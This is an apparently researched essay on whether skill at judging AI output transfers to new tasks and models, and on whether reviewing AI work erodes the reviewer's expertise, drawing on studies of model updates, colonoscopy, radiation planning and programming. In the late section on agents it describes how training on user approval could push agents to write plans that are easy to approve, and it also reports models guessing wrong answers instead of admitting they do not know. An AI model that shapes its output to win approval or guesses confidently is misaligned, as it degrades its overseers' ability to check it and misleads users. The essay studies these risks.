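A person has to acquire a skill before it can transfer. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when professionals can trust their intuition. Kahneman had studied the errors of expert judgement and Klein its successes, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They argue that sound intuition needs a regular environment, in which certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

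Nurses in newborn intensive care units have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers lack the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

AI mistakes are only partly predictable. Leading models make more mistakes with images than with text, but Kelly and colleagues found that a model can answer one question correctly and fail a close variant of it. This doesn't rule out learning to judge AI output, since Kahneman and Klein point out that poker players learn to recognise good bets even though any single bet may lose.

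Feedback is the bigger problem, because someone who accepts or overrides outputs often doesn't find out whether they chose well:

| Decision | What the person usually finds out |
|---|---|
| Accepts a right output | Nothing |
| Accepts a wrong output | Nothing, or a problem appears much later |
| Rejects a right output | Nothing, because they never use it |
| Rejects a wrong output | That it was wrong, if they look into it |

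Suppose a person accepts 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and only 5 of those errors come to light. Accepted outputs will seem 99.5% reliable to them, when the true figure is 95%. A suspicious person has the opposite problem, because every right answer they reject looks like an error they caught. So without feedback, practice can confirm whatever attitude a person started with.

Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where experience teaches the wrong lesson. In one example, an early 20th-century doctor felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who would develop typhoid. He was often right because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

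Telling people their overall error rate may not make them less sure of individual judgments. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt sure about each new candidate. A reviewer who gets a monthly accuracy report might likewise still feel sure about each answer.

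Some jobs provide quick feedback. Kubsch discusses a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of workers who used AI suggestions to answer customers and saw each customer's reaction immediately. During AI outages, the workers still did better than they had before getting the AI, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. They had learned how to deal with customers, which is a different skill from knowing when a suggestion is wrong.

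### When the model changes

An update can make an AI more accurate and still leave its users worse off. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. She learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then, without telling her, the developer releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

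For example, suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients, all in younger patients, and the doctor catches 80% of them, missing 10. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all in elderly patients, whose predictions she accepts without checking, so she misses all 20. Twice as many errors get through, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each box. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, such as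 on every blue square.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors stayed within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. These workers did worse than those whose Marvin was not updated, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

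Following an old rule after an update can cost a worker most of their pay. A worker who knew Marvin's original error pattern perfectly would earn $3.20 per 100 boxes. If the updated Marvin made none of its errors where the old one had, a worker still following the old rule would accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earn 20 cents.

Workers in the game did recover, but they saw the result of every choice immediately. Bansal and colleagues also found that people learned Marvin's errors more easily when a few features defined them and when Marvin made them every time. A language model's errors are less consistent than Marvin's, and users may never find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

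To measure how much an update disrupts what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

They calculated C for simple models that predicted whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay a loan, or a hospital patient would die. In all six comparisons the new version was better overall, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old version had got right (C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76). Most real updates are probably less disruptive, since these old versions had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000.

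Developers can reduce the disruption by changing what they train a model to do. Training normally minimises a measure of error, L. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ × D

D is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. They found that developers could often make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, although a very high compatibility score could reduce accuracy a lot. The method is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its users ask about almost anything and each has learned to trust it on different subjects.

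#### How often models guess

Chatbots also differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the firm reported rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

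Suppose two models each answer half of a set of hard questions correctly. On the other half, the first model gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions and declines the rest, so about 96% of the answers it gives are right. The second gives wrong answers to 59%, so about 63% of its answers are right. Someone who learned to trust the first model's answers would trust the second far too much, while someone who switched from the second to the first would waste time on needless checks.

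The gap is probably smaller in everyday use, where models answer more questions correctly. But a model's accuracy doesn't show how readily it will say it doesn't have an answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals but was less likely to say when it didn't have an answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* similarly reports that Gemini 3 Pro led AA-Omniscience when the benchmark first appeared in November 2025 mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

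A method of checking may carry over to a new model better than a belief about a particular model. For example, users can test a new model with obscure questions in a subject they know well. Over ten questions it can't answer correctly, a model with a 59% guessing rate would guess about six times, while one with a 4% rate would usually not guess at all. Ten such questions are enough to tell those two models apart, but not to distinguish a 4% rate from a 10% rate.

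### When the task changes

Even experts are often good at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Auditors, for example, may judge concrete figures such as unpaid invoices well but be much worse at judging signs of fraud. People also have trouble seeing where their own expertise ends. An accountant who is good at catching tax rules that an AI has invented may therefore feel just as sure when judging its work on an employment contract, even though they have less reason to be.

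Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment on silent errors gives some indirect evidence about new tasks. Past experience with AI agents didn't help programmers fix more errors, but seeing how their first three solutions had done seemed to help them with the next three. All six tasks were short Python exercises, so at most this suggests that people who find out what they missed can apply the lesson to a similar task.

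In ordinary use, people may not draw general lessons from the errors they catch. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates over an academic year. Some students checked ChatGPT's work closely. One noticed during a ten-turn chemical engineering calculation that it had left out density, and gave it the correct equation. But students rarely went from correcting an answer to questioning whether the system was reliable, a kind of trust calibration the researchers found in only 7 of the 36.

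The students also asked nothing about the model itself, such as which version they were using, whether it could search the web or whether it remembered earlier conversations. Its limits came up only when ChatGPT mentioned them. Students who don't notice which model they are using are unlikely to notice when what they learned about it goes out of date.

A chat log can't show everything a student knows, though. It wouldn't show that a student had read about a new version in the news or checked an answer in a textbook unless the student mentioned it. A chatbot also isn't necessarily a good source of information about itself. The chats date from mid-2024 or earlier, when students had less time to get used to these tools.

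Ammari and colleagues suggest that students sometimes showed distrust by leaving. In one chat, ChatGPT recommended a novel that didn't exist, with a full plot summary and a publication date after its stated knowledge cutoff. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues read this as a quiet loss of trust, but the student may equally have gone to look for the book.

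### Teaching people to judge AI

If people don't learn these lessons through use, a course might teach them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes one built around trust calibration. Learners decide whether to accept each output, verify it or pass it to a human expert. They also sort tasks by risk, rating a birthday poem green and a contract clause red.

Komissarov argues that students need to be fooled by a few AI errors, not just told about them. This idea comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. The theory holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument can help people resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a germ. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that this protection transferred to arguments the training hadn't covered.

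That result comes from research on persuasion and may not apply to factual errors. A manipulative advert often uses a recognisable trick, such as a false choice between two options, but an invented tax rule may look exactly like a real one. Komissarov reports that students begin by accepting everything, grow frustrated when the AI fails, and end up trusting it on some tasks more than others. These are informal observations from teaching, with no comparison group, and Komissarov says the idea is untested for AI.

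Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to make trust calibration an explicit goal. They argue that people can't know when to rely on a system unless they understand roughly how it works. In one of their lessons, pupils sort cards of animals by their features, draw their sorting rules as a tree diagram, and then turn the diagram into a program.

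Most existing lessons don't go that deep. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities about machine learning. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, pupils used or ran a model without working on how it functions. This finding supports the claim that schools neglect the subject, but it doesn't show that the proposed lessons would improve pupils' judgement. A pupil who understands a program that sorts animals might not be able to apply that understanding to a chatbot's advice about a contract.

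Evaluations of such courses also need to measure whether students get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Ammari and colleagues note that studies have found gains in knowledge, but that whether teaching leads to practical competence is still an open question. Haritz and colleagues report that AI literacy tends to lower trust in systems whose workings people can't see. A course could do that merely by making students reject more outputs, right and wrong alike, which would change their criterion without improving their discrimination. Evaluators can detect this only if the test includes both right and wrong outputs.

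### Vigilance as a habit

Kubsch makes the most developed case that vigilance can carry over, and separates vigilance into two parts. The first is checking a claim against what a person already knows, which depends on knowledge of the subject. The second is a disposition to take the resulting doubt seriously instead of letting confident prose override it. Kubsch predicts that this disposition will carry across subjects.

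Suppose a student asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. The AI answers that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy is lost. That is wrong, because the ball regains on the way down all the kinetic energy that gravity removed on the way up. The ball loses energy when it hits the floor, where some of it becomes heat and sound. A student who knows that energy is conserved may sense that something is wrong with the answer but accept it anyway because it sounds expert. Learning more physics wouldn't necessarily help this student, who already knew enough to have doubts.

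A student who knew too little physics to find the mistake could still notice that they couldn't connect the answer to anything they knew. Kubsch says the student should then leave the question open and take it to someone who can check. An accountant reading an employment contract could do the same.

In signal detection terms, Kubsch ties discrimination to knowledge and the criterion to the disposition. By this account, people mainly carry a readiness to doubt over to an unfamiliar subject, which doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them. User A, who can't tell them apart at all, would gain nothing by rejecting more answers and guessing instead. Readiness to doubt becomes useful when people have a reliable source and enough time to consult it.

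Kubsch wants teachers to build the disposition by having students practice with an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes confidently wrong. Teachers would prompt students to check its answers at first, then gradually stop prompting them. The argument for training students instead of relying on better tools is that a safe classroom tutor protects them only while they are using it, and they will go on to use many systems that no school controls.

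The claim that skill at judging AI output carries over to new tasks and models remains a prediction. Kubsch says that nobody has tested vigilance as a measured disposition, especially when the AI is confidently wrong, and that it is still unknown whether gradually withdrawing support leaves a disposition that carries over. Kubsch also says that people learn to resist confident prose partly by taking part in practices, such as science, that teach them to look for good reasons. This creates some tension within the theory, because a habit learned in a laboratory might not carry over to other settings.

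de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, worries that prompts could replace the habit they are supposed to build. A professional who reflects on AI output only when the software asks may never learn to do it unasked. With repetition, people may also learn to answer the prompt without thinking, as they do with security warnings. If their employer then changes the software, they lose the prompts and have no habit of their own to fall back on.

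Kubsch proposes withdrawing the prompts before people depend on them, but de Jong raises further difficulties with using such support at work. A novice might benefit from having to think before seeing the AI's suggestion, while an expert might find this tedious or insulting. It is also unclear who should decide which workers need it. Companies that reward speed have little reason to keep a feature that slows people down, particularly if a rival's product leaves it out.

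de Jong also points out that most studies last a single session. Some researchers have followed people for longer, but they have mostly asked whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason independently. Such studies can't settle whether vigilance becomes a habit.

### Does shaping a system teach more?

Very little direct evidence supports or contradicts Andersson and Elmqvist's claim that vigilance transfers poorly. Bansal and colleagues followed people through a change of model, but in a simple game with instant feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers new tasks, but these were much like the old ones. Neither experiment tested whether someone who has spent months checking one kind of AI output is better at checking another.

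The critics' alternative is no better supported. They argue that people who set the conditions in which an AI works learn what kind of system it is, and that this knowledge lasts longer. But it can go out of date too. An author using Loom may learn that its characters agree too easily and that a power cut livens up a scene. If the next model's characters quarrel without help, the author has to start again, much like the workers whose Marvin began to fail on different boxes.

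Shaping a system may have one advantage, quick feedback. A writer who gives a character a secret can soon see how the scene changes, whereas someone who approves a tax answer may not learn for a year that it was wrong. By Kahneman and Klein's account, quick feedback should help the writer learn faster. However, the writer is learning what makes a scene interesting, which might not help them judge whether an answer is true.

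Researchers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning people to spend the same number of hours either checking an AI's answers or adjusting its instructions and source documents. Both groups would then judge a mixture of right and wrong answers, first on a new task with the same model and then on the old task with a new model. Researchers could also tell half of the people checking answers immediately whether each decision was correct, to test whether checking itself teaches little or whether people learn little from it because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

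## Whether judging AI output preserves the expertise it depends on

An accountant who spent years preparing tax returns can use that experience to catch a tax rule that an AI has invented. If the AI prepares the returns and she only checks them, she may slowly lose the knowledge she needs to check them, and her trainees may never acquire it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated plants in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails. But stepping in requires skill and awareness of the process, and people kept up both by doing the routine work. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

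Applied to AI output, the argument has three steps:

1. People need to know a subject to judge an AI's work on it.
2. They gain and keep that knowledge by doing the work.
3. Judging an AI's work takes the place of doing it.

If this argument is right, people get worse at judging AI output the longer they do it. That would be a more serious problem than poor transfer, in which their skill doesn't carry over to new tasks but they are still good at the old one.

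The claim that judging takes the place of doing is the hardest to test, because most studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, and few separate users who check its work from those who hand over the task. That distinction matters because checking can still require thinking about the subject, as when someone checks every line of a tax return.

### Whether a judge needs to know the subject

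In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes how a lack of knowledge can hinder such repairs. Novices built an application that let users enrol by pressing a button, and one group could use AI without restriction. The researchers then sabotaged the code by removing an instruction to wait for data and the steps that undo a failed change, but the application still seemed to work under ideal conditions.

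The novices who had used AI freely mostly looked for the fault in the buttons and other visible parts, not in the code that fetched the data. They could confirm that the buttons existed but didn't understand what should happen after someone pressed one, because the AI's code had worked the first time and they had never needed to find out.

People can catch an obvious error without this kind of knowledge, as when Opus 5.5 didn't use the data given in a physics question. The knowledge matters more when noticing that something is missing requires understanding how the work should be done.

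### Skills that people never form

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what people learn from an AI's advice while using it. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact was covered by three questions. Participants answered the first alone, the second with help, and the third alone to show what they had learned.

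The three experiments had 251, 268 and 221 participants, and a simulated AI gave a different kind of help in each. For comparison, participants also answered some questions without AI and were told only whether they were right. The table shows roughly how much of the possible improvement people achieved. With a gain of 0.34, for example, someone who got half of the first questions right would later get 67% right.

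| Help from the AI | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answer and explanation, after people gave their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only an explanation without an answer led people to learn significantly more than they did without AI. To use the fact about avocados, they had to work out for themselves which meal it supported. A replication found the same. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from these explanations (0.39) than people who don't (0.26).

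Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which can reduce overreliance. Here it produced no measurable learning, so a design that helps people judge a given answer may not improve their knowledge of the subject.

The lack of feedback may explain this result. In another part of the same experiment, people gave their own answer, learned whether it was right and read the same explanation, with no AI involved. Their gain was 0.35, compared with 0.12 for people who gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. Both conditions provided almost the same information, because the simulated AI was always right. But participants had been told that it was "right most of the time but not always", so they couldn't be sure its answer was correct. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people pay closer attention to a verdict on their own answer than to optional advice.

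These experiments come closer than most to testing the effect of judging AI output, because participants saw an answer and decided whether to accept it. However, the answers contained no errors, and finding out why an answer is wrong might teach people more than reading a correct one. The first experiment typically took six minutes, and the researchers measured only immediate learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that people need to judge AI-written code. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining the library's concepts.

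The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did better than only about 23% of those who worked without it. The AI users also weren't significantly faster on average. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial interest in finding this result.

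The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The gap appeared at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. So experienced programmers can also fail to learn a new skill when they use AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

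| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

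The people who had AI write code and then worked to understand it, which resembles careful reviewing, got the highest scores. Those who had AI write everything in much the same way but asked no questions scored less than half as high. This suggests that handing over the task harms learning more than reviewing the result does.

But only two people worked in the way that resembles reviewing, and because they chose to do so, they may have been more curious or better at learning to begin with. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest scores, perhaps because they had handed over the checking as well as the writing.

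All participants were told to finish as fast as they could and were paid the same however much they learned. A programmer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it. But participants had to type questions to a chat assistant, which made them think about the task. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents that need fewer instructions.

AI can also help people learn a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors learning colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Those who trained with software that marks possible growths on the screen later performed better than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. If the benefit is real, it may be because the software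 directs trainees' attention to something they must still examine, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task.

### Skills that people lose

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after.

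Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Such a loss would matter even if the software were always on. A doctor can judge a growth the software has marked by looking at it, but can find one it has missed only by searching the rest of the bowel. Patients therefore still depend on the doctor's ability to detect growths unaided.

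The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The review found no direct evidence of deskilling beyond this study. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed.

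In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can put more effort into others, such as exposing the bowel's whole surface or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI and scheduling practice with it switched off.

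In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials exaggerate this benefit if the doctors in them searched less well on days without AI because they had become used to it.

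A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
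|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. By the end, detection rates had fallen for six of the 13 doctors, risen for five and stayed about the same for two.

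Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marks might search less carefully on a day without them, then recover once the software is gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors had developed a temporary habit of attention rather than lost their skill. That would not reassure hospitals much, since most that adopt AI will keep using it.

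Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose skill, since they did no better with it than without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. But the doctors also gained three years of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

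#### "Intuition rust" among cancer specialists

Some cancer specialists now start from a finished AI plan, so their work is closer to the reviewing that trust calibration assumes than that of colonoscopists, who search alongside their software. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for a hospital network in North America. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and the dosimetrists who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched participants think aloud as they worked.

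The system succeeded by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some specialists said they approved plans too quickly or no longer sensed when something was wrong. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers also watched a dosimetrist, who used to draft three or four plans by hand, stop at one or two after seeing the AI's.

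By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, and these dosimetrists took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal, and the paper reports no measurements of their earlier speed or of whether they had become worse at finding faults in AI plans. Participants had also spent months in workshops discussing the effects of AI, which may have made them more likely to notice or report a decline.

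The study is still useful because it shows how a reviewer's work can change while its results look good. Reviewers were supposed to compare the AI's plan with alternatives, but they gradually stopped producing any. This suggests that reviewing can preserve expertise if it includes some of the original work, and that people who are free to skip that work often will. Senior doctors still did that work in unusual cases, where they sometimes ignored the AI's plan altogether.

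### Whether people notice what they don't know

People who know their skill is slipping can practise or hand difficult cases to someone else. AI makes the decline harder to notice, because the quality of finished work no longer shows how much its author knows. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) makes this point by citing two earlier studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved problems in the style of the law-school admission test. In the first study, people using AI scored about 3 points above a standard baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

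This doesn't establish that AI made them worse at judging themselves, since people often overestimate their performance even without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI. Participants predicted how many of the six questions on a final test they would get right. On average, people in every group slightly underestimated themselves. The groups did not differ significantly in how far off their predictions were, or in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

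Shen and Tamkin's programmers reported learning more when they worked without AI than with it, so they seem to have had some idea of what AI users missed. The cancer specialists who complained that their intuition was rusting had also noticed a change. People may find it easier to sense that they are learning less than to say how much of a given task they could have done alone.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

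Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users must approve an agent's actions, follow a long plan and anticipate harm while trying to do their own work, and that extended use of AI weakens the knowledge and critical thinking this oversight requires.

They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve plans that are short and confidently worded, developers who treat those approvals as successes may train agents to produce plans that are easy to approve, which would give users even less reason to think.

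The evidence for the slogan is weaker than its wording suggests. The main studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skills include the Polish colonoscopy study and the study of cancer specialists, which shares an author, Passi, with their paper. Another study they cite found less brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but those people were using AI to produce work, not overseeing it. These studies give reason to worry about heavy AI use, but they don't show that careful oversight causes the harm.

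Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to do a task themselves, review an AI's attempts, or accept those attempts unread, and then testing everyone without AI. If reviewers kept their skills while people who accepted the work unread lost theirs, the remedy would be to make sure that people actually check the AI's work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes a related programme that would link records of people's AI use to independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Fan argues that current usage data show people applying the expertise they already have, but not whether they are developing more.

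#### Keeping skills in use

Mitchell and colleagues divide responsibility for the problem between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could build in cognitive forcing, or group related actions so users can review them together. Employers could rotate staff between tasks, schedule breaks and plant known errors. They could also stop rewarding people for how much work they approve, and assign oversight to people who don't benefit from approval.

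Most of these measures would help people pay attention today. To preserve expertise, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. One of the cancer specialists already did this by making at least one plan a week by hand. Someone who prepares ten plans a week would lose only about a tenth of the time that AI saves, but nobody knows whether one plan in ten is enough to preserve expertise.

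People may not stick to such a rule unless someone enforces it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite stricter warnings in the second study. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning, but employees under pressure to finish quickly face a similar temptation.

Another of the specialists turned practice into a weekly game. Colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running the system, and the closest guess won a coffee. The game makes people think through the case and gives them feedback within minutes, but it rewards them for matching the AI's plan even when that plan is wrong.

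AI can also coach people by criticising their work, rather than having them judge its output. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied this on Lichess, a chess site where players can have an AI far stronger than any human assess every move of a finished game. They analysed 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against chess programs.

Players who used the feedback improved, but Riedl and Bogert found that the players' motivation explained the gains. To separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation, they used differences in access to the tool, such as whether a player had discovered it yet and how much other people used it that day, since use drops during outages. After this correction, the feedback had no effect on learning on average. The correction depends on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that motivated players don't discover the tool sooner.

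Players asked for feedback after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, so they often skipped the games they could have learned the most from. Stronger players were more willing to examine their losses and gained more from the tool, which widened the skill gap. An employer who merely offers staff an AI coach might therefore see the largest gains among those who are already the most skilled.

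Riedl and Bogert also found that AI feedback led players towards a narrower range of strategies. This could be a drawback for people who learn from an AI and then have to judge its work, because they add the most when they don't make the same mistakes as the AI. The chess AI rarely makes mistakes that a human could catch, so the study couldn't test this.

#### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that AI's effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work proceeds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since doctors' detection rates were no lower after months of using AI. However, finding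 polyps is a much narrower task than supervising an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records of what agents do help, but argue that these tools won't solve the problem. A person needs knowledge to use an explanation, they say, and no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who lacks the right skills. The nutrition experiments partly support them, because people learned nothing measurable from explanations that came with an answer. But people did learn from the same explanations when the AI withheld its answer, so the design of a tool can make a large difference.

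The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training AI on human approval won't work well if the people giving approval have stopped judging carefully. Their reply is strongest for work where AI still makes serious mistakes. If an AI became so reliable at tax returns that checking them did more harm than good, accountants could lose the skill of preparing them, much as most people have given up long division. Until then, a firm needs some accountants who still prepare returns themselves, including younger ones who will remain after today's experts retire.
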